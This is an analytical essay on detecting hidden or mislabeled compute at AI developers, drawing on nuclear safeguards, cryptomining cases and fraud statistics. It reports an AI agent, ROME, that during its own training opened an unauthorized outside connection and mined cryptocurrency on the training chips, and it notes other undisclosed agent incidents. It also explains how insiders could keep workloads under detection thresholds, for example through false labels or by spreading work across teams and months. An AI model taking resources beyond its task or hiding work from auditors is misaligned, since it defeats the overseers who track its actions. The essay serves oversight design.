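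Financial auditors decide how large an error has to be to matter, then collect enough evidence to find errors of that size. They can usually meet a lower threshold by testing more. If they can't get enough evidence, they have to consider whether they can still give a clean opinion. But an auditor of compute can't shrink the residual by reading more job records.

Raising the materiality threshold for work that is hard to measure precisely would give the widest tolerance to exploratory research, where plans are vaguest and a false label is least likely to be caught. Accounting has a precedent for this in SAB 99, which quotes an older principle that the tolerable error may grow as the attainable precision falls. Investors can accept that because they know nobody can predict the cost of a lawsuit to the dollar.

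The gap grows with the company. On the invented 1,000-chip cluster, the usual residual is 7,000 chip-hours. If it normally varies by no more than a tenth, or 700 chip-hours, from month to month, an unrecorded retraining job of 20,000 chip-hours stands out. At a company with 100,000 chips and the same proportions, the residual is 700,000 chip-hours and varies by up to 70,000. The same job would fall within that normal variation, although the resulting model would be just as dangerous.

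The larger company's auditor should therefore report both that an unrecorded job of 20,000 chip-hours would matter and that the totals can't reliably reveal one. If the auditor instead set materiality at 1% of monthly capacity, or 720,000 chip-hours, the books would seem precise enough, but an insider could fit 36 jobs of 20,000 chip-hours under the threshold every month.

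## How large must an undeclared workload be before the totals reveal it?

To set a detection threshold, an auditor needs to know how much the residual varies from month to month when developers report honestly. If it barely varies, even a small secret project will stand out, but if it varies a lot, the same project will look like normal variation.

### Setting the alarm

The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, or s, which is roughly how far a typical month is from the average. When many small, unrelated errors add up, the totals tend to follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of months within one s of the average and about 95% within two.

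The invented company with 1,000 chips has a residual that averages 7,000 chip-hours. The auditor first chooses how many false alarms to tolerate, say 5% of honest months. On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 s above the average. If s is 700, that is about 1,150 chip-hours, so the auditor will investigate any month with a residual above 8,150 chip-hours.

Now somebody runs a secret project outside the log. Its chip-hours add to the residual, so the whole bell curve moves up by the size of the project. A project of 1,150 chip-hours moves the average to 8,150, exactly on the alarm line. Ordinary errors will put half of such months above the line and half below it, so the auditor will miss the project half the time. To catch it 95% of the time, the average has to be another 1.645 s above the line, so that only one month in 20 falls below it by luck. Adding the two steps gives the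 formula:

detection threshold = 1.645 s + 1.645 s ≈ 3.3 s

For this company, the threshold is about 2,300 chip-hours. The insider's project of 30,000 was thirteen times that size.

| Unrecorded workload (chip-hours) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 700 | 26% |
| 1,150 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 64% |
| 2,300 | 95% |

Both rates are choices. At a 5% false alarm rate, an honest company has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly checks. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, generally choose a small rate, such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies they have to investigate. A 1% rate would cut the company's chance over the year to 11% but raise the detection threshold to about 4 s.

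The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Baker and colleagues suggest that treaty inspectors with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then investigate particular sites or people more closely, and reserve switching off whole clusters for extreme cases. If the first response is a question to the cluster's administrators, one false alarm every 20 months is tolerable.

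Estimating s is harder than using it. According to ESARDA, the European association for research on nuclear safeguards, the IAEA estimates random and systematic errors from a database that pairs more than 30 years of its own measurements with the values countries declared. An AI company might have one year of useful records, from a cluster it has since doubled in size. Even if nothing changed during that year, twelve monthly residuals only narrow the true s to between about 0.7 and 1.7 times the estimate. The errors also may not follow a bell curve. One logging bug can produce a monthly residual far larger than any the auditor has seen, so the true rate of false alarms could be well above 5%.

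### A fleet of 100,000 chips

A company with 100,000 chips can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 720-hour month. The error rates in the table are assumptions, because large developers don't publish the figures needed to calculate s.

| s as a share of capacity | s in chip-hours | Detection threshold | Same threshold as chips running all month | Comparison it might describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
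| 10% | 7.2 million | 23.7 million | 32,900 | Budget comparison against the original plan |
| 1% | 720,000 | 2.4 million | 3,290 | Capacity comparison with rough figures for idle time and repairs |
| 0.1% | 72,000 | 237,000 | 329 | Capacity comparison with good counters and a complete log |

The 10% row seems reasonable for a budget, given exploratory research, failed jobs and borrowed chips. The 25 independent research teams considered earlier varied by 6.5% of their combined budget, and real teams are less independent than that. The 0.1% row corresponds to a residual of about 1% of capacity that varies by a tenth of its size. This may be optimistic, because on Japan's SAKURAONE cluster, plausible mistakes about downtime alone could have amounted to 0.23% of capacity over three months.

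In the middle row, the totals could reveal an unrecorded project using about 3,300 chips for a month. That is roughly the scale Baker and colleagues had in mind for treaties. A company worried about its own insiders would want to find much smaller projects.

### What fits under the threshold

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy this entire fleet for 54 days, which would be noticeable without statistical analysis. But many useful models take much less compute to train.

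*Olmo 3* (2025), the paper that introduced the Allen Institute's model, cites a cost of $5.576 million in H800 time for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model. At $2 an hour, that is about 2.8 million chip-hours. The base of the larger Olmo 3 model took 1.12 million. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that V3's successor, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 685 billion for models built on the V3 design, so a current model of this kind may well take more chip-hours.

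Later stages of training usually take less compute. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) at four learning rates, which control how much each step changes the model. Each run used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four runs took about 36,900 chip-hours in total.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) itemises the training of a model for Indian languages. The longest phase of continued pretraining took about 25,100 chip-hours, fine-tuning took 17,200 and the released reinforcement learning run took 763. These figures leave out discarded runs and retries. By contrast, the Cantonese model described in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used most of its compute on reinforcement learning, which took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all the other stages together. Failed attempts raised the reinforcement learning total to 2,472.

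Researchers often work at an even smaller scale. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch took 6,300 chip-hours, using 160 chips for 40 hours. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a reinforcement learning run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters took four chips about three days, or up to 288 chip-hours. One of the fine-tunes in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) took 12 chip-hours and cost $24. The training runs in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) took between 8 and 18 chip-hours.

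The last column below gives the largest s, as a share of the fleet's monthly capacity, at which the totals would still reveal each workload. The sources used different Nvidia chips, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Workload | Chip-hours | Chips running all month | Largest s that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, full training | 2.8 million | 3,900 | 1.2% |
| Olmo 3, larger base model | 1.12 million | 1,560 | 0.5% |
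| Olmo 3, four fine-tuning attempts | 36,900 | 51 | 0.016% |
| Indian-language model, longest pretraining phase | 25,100 | 35 | 0.011% |
| Indian-language model, fine-tuning | 17,200 | 24 | 0.007% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, pretraining | 6,300 | 9 | 0.003% |
| Cantonese model, reinforcement learning | 1,700 | 2.4 | 0.0007% |
| Reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model | 288 | 0.4 | 0.0001% |
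| Small fine-tune | 12 | 0.02 | 0.000005% |

If s is 1%, the totals would reveal only the training of DeepSeek-V3. If s is 0.1%, they would also reveal the training of the Olmo 3 base model, but none of the workloads below it in the table.

These are mostly small models, and retraining a developer's best model would take more compute. But an insider could use 50 times as much compute as the reinforcement learning run on the 8-billion-parameter model and still need only 14,400 chip-hours, which is 6% of the lowest threshold in the fleet table. Misuse that only involves running an existing model may need even less.

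In the section on materiality, the invented security staff estimated that someone could retrain a model for a hidden purpose with 20,000 chip-hours. Detecting that much computing reliably in this fleet's monthly totals would require s to be no more than about 6,100 chip-hours, which is less than four minutes per chip over the month. Restarting a server could take longer than that. For a fleet of this size, no realistic improvement in record-keeping will make the monthly total precise enough to reveal a workload this small.

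### Watching for a year

An auditor can also add up the residuals for several months. Independent errors partly cancel, because some months have too much unexplained time and others too little. The standard deviation of the total therefore grows only with the square root of the number of months. If s is 1% of monthly capacity, or 720,000 chip-hours, the standard deviation for a year is √12 (about 3.5) times that, or 2.5 million chip-hours, and the threshold is 8.2 million.

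The threshold falls from 3.3% of one month's capacity to 0.95% of the year's 864 million chip-hours, but the number of chip-hours it represents more than triples. An insider who trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in one month has about a 99% chance of setting off that month's alarm. If the insider spreads the same work evenly over the year, the chance of setting off the annual alarm is only about 30%, and each monthly check has about a 9% chance of an alarm, compared with 5% when nothing is wrong.

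The annual check is still worth having because it limits how much someone can take slowly. Without it, a project could use several hundred thousand undeclared chip-hours every month and rarely set off an alarm. Nuclear inspectors likewise distinguish abrupt diversion, taking a large amount at once, from protracted diversion, taking it in small amounts over time, and they keep running totals across accounting periods.

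Adding months together does not remove a constant bias. If a cluster's counters always under-report idle time by 0.5% of capacity, the residual will be 360,000 chip-hours too high every month and 4.3 million too high for the year. If the auditor knows only that the bias could be about that large in either direction, the annual threshold doubles to 1.9% of capacity, or about 16 million chip-hours. Adding more years of records cannot bring the threshold below 1.6%.

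Comparing each month's residual with the company's own past average instead of with zero cancels out a constant bias, but it also hides a constant secret project. If an insider was already using 300,000 chip-hours a month when the auditor calculated the average, the average includes those chip-hours. The auditor therefore has to explain the average residual as well as changes in it, as the smaller company's auditor did with the 7,000 chip-hours.

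### Fifty smaller ledgers

Checking parts of the fleet separately can work better than waiting, because a secret project within one part is then compared with the errors of that part alone. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips is divided into 50 teams of 2,000, whose use varies independently around their budgets. If s for the whole fleet is 720,000 chip-hours, s for each team is 720,000 ÷ √50, or about 102,000. The threshold for one team is 3.3 times that, or about 335,000 chip-hours, which is one-seventh of the threshold for the whole fleet.

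But the auditor now runs 50 tests a month. At a 5% false-alarm rate, two or three honest teams will set off an alarm in an average month, and there is a 92% chance of at least one. To keep the company-wide chance of a false alarm near 5%, the auditor must cut each team's false-alarm rate to 0.1%. That moves the alarm line from 1.645 s to 3.09 s above the average and raises the threshold to about 482,000 chip-hours per team. This is still far better than 2.4 million, provided the insider keeps the project within one team. An insider who could spread 2 million chip-hours evenly over all 50 teams would add only 40,000 to each, well below the threshold.

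These figures hold only if each team's s is about 7% of its budget of 1.44 million chip-hours. Research teams may be much less predictable. The hypothetical team that might run its large test zero, one or two times had a standard deviation of a third of its budget. If such a team had 2,000 chips, the threshold would be about 1.6 million chip-hours, even before the correction for 50 tests. Comparing the team's use with its budget would be close to useless, because the threshold exceeds the entire budget.

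Lending between teams also breaks the assumption that their totals vary independently. A loan lowers one team's total and raises another's by the same amount, so the fleet's total barely changes. An auditor who estimates each team's variation by dividing the fleet's by √50 will therefore get a figure that is much too low and raise many false alarms about borrowers. If each team's use really varied by 20% of its budget, the corrected threshold would be nearly 1.4 million chip-hours instead of 482,000.

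For the capacity comparison, dividing the fleet by machine makes more sense than dividing it by team. If the fleet is split into fifty groups of 2,000 chips, each group has its own jobs, idle time and repairs, and a loan between teams doesn't move chips from one group to another. The arithmetic is the same as for independent teams, but the assumption of independence is easier to defend.

How much accounting precision a company loses as it grows also depends partly on whether errors on different machines are independent. The 1,000-chip company had an s of 700 chip-hours. If 100 such clusters made unrelated errors, their combined s would be 7,000 chip-hours, giving a threshold of 23,000. If one faulty clock or logging program affected them all in the same way, s would be 70,000 and the threshold 230,000. A large fleet probably falls between the two, because its machines break down separately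 but run much of the same software. Finding shared errors is therefore more useful than refining the records of individual machines.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have been making this calculation for decades. The IAEA compares the material that a plant's records say should be there with the material that the operator finds when taking a physical inventory. The difference is called "material unaccounted for":

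material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

The agency also has something like a materiality threshold, called the significant quantity. It is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. The figure depends on what someone could do with the material, so it is the same for a plant of any size.

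For countable items such as fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any difference calls for an investigation. For liquids and powders, the IAEA expects some difference because nobody can measure them perfectly. A company's chips are also countable, so an auditor shouldn't accept measurement error as an explanation for a missing one. Chip-hours are more like liquids and powders, so some difference is to be expected.

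Reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, are the hardest case. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisits a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. The calculation uses the formula above, with the same 95% detection probability and 5% false alarm rate. With a 1% measurement error and one inventory a year, the detection threshold is 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Detecting one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would require an error of about 0.03%. In 2001, the IAEA's expected error for such plants was still 1%.

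The agency responded by adopting a relaxed goal based on what its measurements could detect, but later dropped it. Lyman notes that some people saw dropping it as a move to stricter standards, but suggests that it could also have been a way to hide how poor the measurements were. An AI company that sets its materiality threshold at whatever its totals can detect would be adopting the same kind of relaxed goal.

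Persistent errors can add up to a large discrepancy, as they did at Japan's older plant at Tokai. In January 2003, the government said that the plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977, a discrepancy of about 25 significant quantities. A few months later it cut the figure to 59 kilograms. The science ministry blamed a computational error and ruled out the removal of any plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman reports that the government attributed the other 147 kilograms to liquid waste (106 kilograms), the metal casings of the fuel (12) and radioactive decay (29). He doubts that anyone could have known these amounts so precisely. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

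Some of the errors at Tokai were systematic. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that past differences between the plutonium expected in the fuel and the amount measured at the plant had a bias specific to each type of reactor. Twenty-five years of additional measurements would not average out that bias. The remaining 59 kilograms were still more than seven significant quantities.

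Officials can also come to treat a large tolerance as reassurance. When the British plant at Sellafield could not account for nearly 66 pounds (about 30 kilograms) of plutonium, the country's atomic energy authority called the amount "within international standards" and said there was no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. That may well have been true, but a discrepancy of normal size could be either a real loss or a measurement error.

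Totals can reveal a large loss, but sometimes too late to prevent most of it. Later in 2005, Sellafield's operator disclosed a leak of solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium from a pipe at one of its plants. The accountants gave the first warning in March, when they noticed an abnormal difference while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. By then the leak had been going on for about eight months, and staff took another month to confirm it.

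### What the inspectors added

Ehinger and Johnson write that people always recognised that measurements could not statistically detect the loss of a significant quantity from a plant as large as Rokkasho. The IAEA and its partners therefore supplemented the totals with other kinds of evidence.

They took inventories of the material in process about every ten days and monitored the solutions in the tanks between inventories. They installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, and built a laboratory on site to analyse samples quickly. Inspectors could also visit or take samples at random and at short notice. Ehinger and Johnson still considered the observations of well-trained inspectors in the plant to be the most valuable resource.

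More frequent inventories lower the threshold for a sudden theft, because less material passes through the plant between them. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could detect the abrupt loss of 8 kilograms, but a full inventory takes about a week, which would leave no time to run the plant. AI companies have an advantage because software could reconcile a cluster's accounts every night. If the fleet's monthly s of 720,000 chip-hours came from 30 independent days, the threshold for one day would be about 430,000 chip-hours, before any correction for running 30 tests. Daily accounting would therefore help against someone who takes 18,000 chips for a day, but would do little against someone who takes 100 chips for a year.

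Much of the equipment at Rokkasho also produced data for both the inspectors and the Japanese authorities, and sometimes the operator. Protecting shared systems from tampering proved difficult and expensive. Ehinger and Johnson recommend separate instruments wherever possible. They also advise against giving the operator the inspectors' measurements before it has declared its own figures, since it could adjust its declaration to match. A compute auditor could apply the same rule by requiring administrators to submit the job log before they see the chip-counter or power-meter readings. Otherwise, an administrator who knows there are 37,000 unexplained chip-hours could add 30,000 to the repair log.

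### When the books balance

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of concealing a diversion of nuclear material. Someone can take material and let the loss appear as material unaccounted for, hoping it looks like measurement error. Or they can falsify the records, for example by overstating how much the plant discarded as waste, so that the books balance.

An unrecorded workload is like the first method, and the detection formula applies to it unless it runs on chips that another job already holds. A misdescribed workload is closer to the second, and leaves no residual in the capacity comparison, whatever its size. An insider could use 2.8 million chip-hours to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 under a false label, and an auditor would find no unexplained chip-hours, even with perfect instruments and an s of zero.

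False compute labels are in one way harder to catch than false plutonium records. If an operator claims to have discarded 10 kilograms of plutonium but discarded only two, an inspector can find the discrepancy by measuring the waste. The insider's log entry has the correct number of chip-hours but a false purpose, so measuring the quantity again doesn't expose the false label.

The budget comparison offers only a little protection. If exploratory research gets a quarter of the fleet's capacity, its monthly allocation is 18 million chip-hours. If s is 10% of that allocation, the threshold is 5.9 million, more than twice what the insider needs. Even that threshold applies only if the secret project is added to the usual research. A research director could cancel 2.8 million chip-hours of real experiments and give the time to the private model, leaving the total where managers expected it.

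Scher and Thiergart count unverified chip-hours instead of unrecorded ones. So even if the residual is zero, all 18 million exploratory chip-hours count as time in which an insider could have trained a model, until somebody checks them.

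## How have hidden workloads on real computers come to light?

In the best-documented cases of hidden computing, the culprits were mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a digital currency's network in return for new coins. Mining turns computing into money with little other work, so it tempts people who can use big machines without paying for them. No published account of the five cases below attributes the discovery to a comparison of capacity with job records. In one case the victims compared usage with payments, but the culprit talked his way past their questions.

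| Case | Who ran it | Size | Duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2014 | A user of the research cluster | "Significant resources" | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two US universities, reported 2014 | A researcher | Over $150,000 of computing | Not reported | Reports to an inspector general |
| Sarov, Russia, 2017 | Three employees | About $17,700 of damage | May to September | An attempt to connect to the internet |
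| Two cloud providers, 2021 | A customer, Charles Parks | Over $3.5 million of computing | January to August | Not reported, but the providers had queried his usage and unpaid bills |
| Alibaba Cloud servers, 2025 | An AI agent in training | Not reported | On and off, over several training runs | Firewall alerts |

### Miners on research machines

The researcher in the second row used $150,000 of computing on supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation to make bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The foundation's Office of Inspector General (NSF OIG) told Congress about the case in March 2014. It had received reports of the abuse but didn't identify who made them. The researcher claimed to be testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests, and both noted possible attempts at concealment. The universities had probably metered the usage, since someone could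 put a price on it. If so, the workload was recorded but misdescribed, and comparing recorded usage with capacity would not have revealed it.

Much less is public about the Harvard case. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* reports that an official emailed users to say that someone had been mining on the Odyssey cluster to take part in a contest, and had permanently lost access. insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014) gives the cluster's size as 14,000 processor cores. A Harvard researcher who invested in dogecoin guessed that many days of mining could have earned hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands. In the email, the official complained of "significant resources", so administrators may have noticed an unusually heavy load, which would be a rough comparison of totals, but officials declined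 to comment.

In the Russian case, three employees of the nuclear centre in the closed city of Sarov mined bitcoin, mostly at night, on computers nobody was using, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). One went to prison for more than three years. Early coverage, such as Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018), described the machines as powerful government supercomputers, but the court's press service later said they were unused work computers on the institute's local network, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019).

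An attempt to connect a supercomputer to the internet, when it was supposed to stay offline, alerted the centre's security department, according to OFM's *Russian scientists arrested for 'Bitcoin mining plot'* (2018). If the first attempt set off the alarm, it seems odd that the mining lasted for months. The miners may have used the local network for most of that time and tried the internet late, or the security staff may have been slow.

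Of the five cases, a capacity comparison would have had the best chance of detecting the one at Sarov. Machines busy at night with no matching job would enlarge the residual, but only if somebody measured idle time on the machines themselves. Colleagues were less likely to notice, because the miners took computing time that nobody else wanted.

### An agent that mined during its own training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI model that writes and runs code to complete tasks. The developers trained it with reinforcement learning in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain its actions. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach the internal network.

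The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times and in more than one training run. The engineers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their system records and the logs of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They found that the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used some of the training chips for mining, although nobody had asked it to do either and its tasks didn't require them.

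The developers say their first signal of the diversion came from security monitoring, not the training curves. A legitimate training job already held those chips, so the chip-hour accounts probably wouldn't have revealed the diversion either, unless it slowed the training enough for someone to ask why. The paper doesn't say how much computing was lost, so the amount may have been tiny.

The engineers did, however, reconcile two independent logs, comparing them event by event to look for entries that coincided in time. This method works on a workload of any size, as long as the workload does something that the other log records.

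No frontier developer has given a comparable account of agents taking chips for themselves. Agents at these companies have misbehaved in other ways, and the misbehavior hasn't always been discovered quickly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents that it rated critical. The disclosed incidents involved financial, medical and government data, so they are evidence about how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed, not about compute accounting.

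### The customer who explained himself

Parks was a cloud customer rather than an insider, but his case is the closest thing to a field test of reconciliation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, described it in August 2025 in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Parks used several names and companies to open accounts with two well-known cloud providers, persuaded them to raise his limits, and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency without paying for the machines. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

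Cloud providers meter usage because they bill for it, so their records included these chip-hours, but the stated purpose was false. Parks told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed.

The providers noticed questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balance, but he deflected their questions about both. According to the prosecutors' earlier announcement, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), he had also talked them into deferring his bills. The scheme ran for about eight months, and he was arrested in April 2024, more than two and a half years after it ended.

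It helped that the providers were checking one customer's account. A few million dollars would go unnoticed in a large cloud company's total, but it stands out when a single customer hasn't paid. The unpaid bill only gave the providers a reason to ask about the usage, and the person best placed to answer was the thief. An auditor who asks a developer's research director about an overrun is in much the same position, except that the director's answer will be far more plausible than the thief's story about a school that didn't exist. An internal team also doesn't usually run up a debt that somebody outside wants to collect.

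### How big were they?

At the $2 an hour used earlier for a modern AI chip, the dollar figures convert roughly into chip-hours. (The actual machines were older and very different, and the Sarov figure is the court's estimate of damage, which may not be the price of the computing.)

| Case | Equivalent chip-hours | Equivalent chips, running throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Sarov | 8,850 | 2 or 3 |
| Two US universities | 75,000 | Duration unknown |
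| Parks | 1.75 million | About 300 |

On the invented fleet of 100,000 chips, even Parks's workload would have averaged 0.3% of capacity. That is slightly less than the smallest workload anyone could reliably detect from the monthly total under the most optimistic assumptions.

The people in these cases stole enough computing to do something that matters, though they used it to mine cryptocurrency. The fictional security staff thought that 20,000 chip-hours, or about $40,000, would be enough to retrain a model for a hidden purpose, and the researcher at the two universities took almost four times that. Parks's $3.5 million is more than 60% of the training cost quoted for DeepSeek-V3.

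### How fraud usually comes to light

Five cases are too few for a percentage, but a much larger sample exists for financial fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. It comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate people who defraud their employers. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected, according to the press release that Folsom Local News reposted as *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026).

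Here is how the main methods of detection compare.

| First detected by | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | $100,000 | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | $100,000 | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | $80,000 | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | $150,000 | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | $90,000 | 7 months |
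| External audit | 2% | $375,000 | 18 months |

Tips exposed more than eight times as many frauds as reconciliation did. The frauds that reconciliation caught were found sooner, after 8 months instead of 12, and had a larger median loss. Detection thresholds would roughly predict this, since a total is most likely to reveal someone who takes a lot in a short time. The figures don't prove that explanation, because reconciliation may also be more common in the parts of a business where people can steal quickly.

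External audit has the worst record here. ACFE found that 83% of the victims had external audits of their financial statements. Those audits were the first to detect only about one in 40 of the frauds at those organisations. Internal audit departments, which 80% of the victims had, were the first to detect nearly a fifth of the frauds where they existed. In their defence, external auditors are mostly looking for material misstatements, and the median losses in the table are all less than a fifth of the $2 million materiality threshold set by the invented manufacturer's auditor.

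Organisations that held surprise audits had median fraud losses and durations about half those of organisations that didn't. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report suspicions had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Well-run organisations probably have more of these controls and also less fraud for other reasons, so the controls can't explain all of the difference.

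### Did the totals fail, or did nobody add them up?

This evidence suggests that comparing totals rarely exposes hidden use. Businesses have reconciled their accounts for centuries and can count money to the penny, yet reconciliation is how only one fraud in 20 is first discovered. The computing cases are similar, in that the hidden workloads were exposed by a firewall, a security department and some unnamed informants. Only one set of victims questioned the numbers, and they were lied to.

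The other reading is that hardly anyone had tried to reconcile usage. University clusters are often far from full, and as long as researchers get their results there is little reason to account for every hour of computing time. Nothing in the published accounts of Harvard, the two universities or Sarov suggests that administrators routinely compared measured activity with the job log. If they didn't, these cases don't show how well reconciliation works.

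The 5% figure also understates how well reconciliation protects money. A careful bookkeeper who wants to steal, and knows that someone checks the bank balance every month, will invent a supplier and pay its invoices so that the books balance, rather than simply take cash. Reconciliation has blocked the easier method, but when a colleague's tip eventually exposes the invented supplier, the fraud is recorded as detected by a tip. Counting chip-hours would presumably push insiders towards false labels in the same way.

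Both readings have some merit, but they apply to different workloads. Parks gave a false purpose for computing that the providers had metered. The agent worked inside a job that had already been allocated its chips, and the researcher at the two universities had probably used metered time as well. No capacity comparison would have caught these cases, so the pessimistic reading is right for them. We can learn very little from the cases about work that is missing from the log. Sarov is the only likely example, and the amounts there were so small that checking the totals might not have helped.

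### Who gets onto the list

The table includes only cases that were detected, so it omits miners who set off no alarm and drew no complaint from colleagues. ACFE's table likewise omits undiscovered frauds. Its 43% for tips is a share of detected frauds, so it doesn't measure the chance that a given fraud will produce a tip.

Bias in which cases become public can also make reconciliation look less effective than it is. An administrator who spots an unexplained load and kills the job the same afternoon may tell nobody outside the organisation. Prosecutors and inspectors general publish the cases that went further. Reconciliation could therefore be catching many small abuses that leave no public record.

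Mining is also unusually conspicuous on somebody else's computer. A miner normally has to exchange data with the currency's network, and a firewall can recognise that traffic. The miner then has to turn the coins into money. Parks moved his through exchanges and banks, bought a Mercedes-Benz, and boasted in a YouTube video about the script he had written. Someone secretly training a model could use data already on the cluster and save the result to the company's own storage. They need not create any outside traffic unless they copy the model elsewhere, and there need be no proceeds to launder. Administrators at an AI developer also expect to find training runs on its machines, so another one is unlikely to surprise them.

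The remaining way to discover a hidden workload is a tip from someone who knows about it, but the fraud figures may overstate how likely that is. Employees supplied 55% of the tips in ACFE's cases, while about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. A private model has no customers or unpaid suppliers to complain about it. The tip would have to come from a colleague, and an insider who can hand the work to AI agents may need few colleagues to help.

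## What would reveal smaller workloads, and what would it cost research?

A company that can't rely on a tip has to examine individual jobs as well as totals to find small workloads. In the invented example, even at best, the monthly total for the fleet of 100,000 chips would miss the 20,000 chip-hour retraining job that worried the security staff. Several measures would find workloads that small, but they take up reviewers' and researchers' time and expose some of the company's secrets.

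### Start with the biggest jobs

The least burdensome measure is to sort jobs by size and review the largest. On the SAKURAONE cluster, Konishi and colleagues found that jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of the total but used 73.3% of chip time. Jobs on four servers or fewer made up 86.4% of the total but used only 4.6%. A reviewer who checked the other 13.6% of jobs would cover about 95% of the compute.

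SAKURAONE served a single project, and large jobs take a smaller share of chip time on clusters with more varied work. On Meta's two research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found that over 90% of jobs were smaller than one server and that these jobs used under 10% of chip time. But jobs on 256 or more chips took only 66% of chip time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller. A company that reviewed only jobs of that size could leave almost half its compute unexamined.

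The small jobs also use a lot of compute in total. If the fleet of 100,000 chips had SAKURAONE's distribution, jobs on four servers or fewer would use about 3.3 million chip-hours a month. That is enough to run 165 of the retraining jobs or to train one model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

Most small jobs are tasks like preparing data and testing models, which often leave the chips idle. Konishi and colleagues found that single-server jobs spent 69.2% of their time with the chips less than 20% busy, while the typical job on 17 to 32 servers kept them 98.4% busy. A small job that keeps its chips busy for days is therefore unusual, and software can flag it. Many flagged jobs will be legitimate fine-tuning, but the list will be much shorter than the full log.

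Reviewers should rank work by total chip-hours rather than by the number of chips. An eight-chip server running for a week would not look large, but it uses 1,344 chip-hours, so 15 such jobs would be enough for the retraining project.

### Sampling chip-hours

For the jobs that nobody reviews individually, a company could borrow monetary unit sampling from financial auditors. They treat every dollar in the accounts as a separate item, draw dollars at random, and check the invoice each one belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one. A compute auditor would draw at random from the month's recorded chip-hours and review the jobs they came from.

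Suppose a hidden workload holds a share p of the recorded chip-hours. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, the auditor sets that probability to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small shares, this is close to 3 ÷ p. If reviewers recognise a false description only 30% of the time, p in the formula becomes 0.3p. The table assumes that recorded jobs use all of the fleet's 72 million chip-hours a month.

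| Hidden workload (chip-hours) | Share of the month | Samples if reviewers always recognise it | Samples if they recognise it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720,000 | 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 72,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.028% | 10,800 | 36,000 |

Combining the two measures reduces the work. If reviewers read every job on 17 or more servers, they only need to sample the remaining 26.7% of chip time, or about 19 million chip-hours. To find a workload of 20,000 chip-hours hidden there, they would need about 2,900 samples if they always recognized the workload when they sampled it, and about 9,600 if they recognized it 30% of the time.

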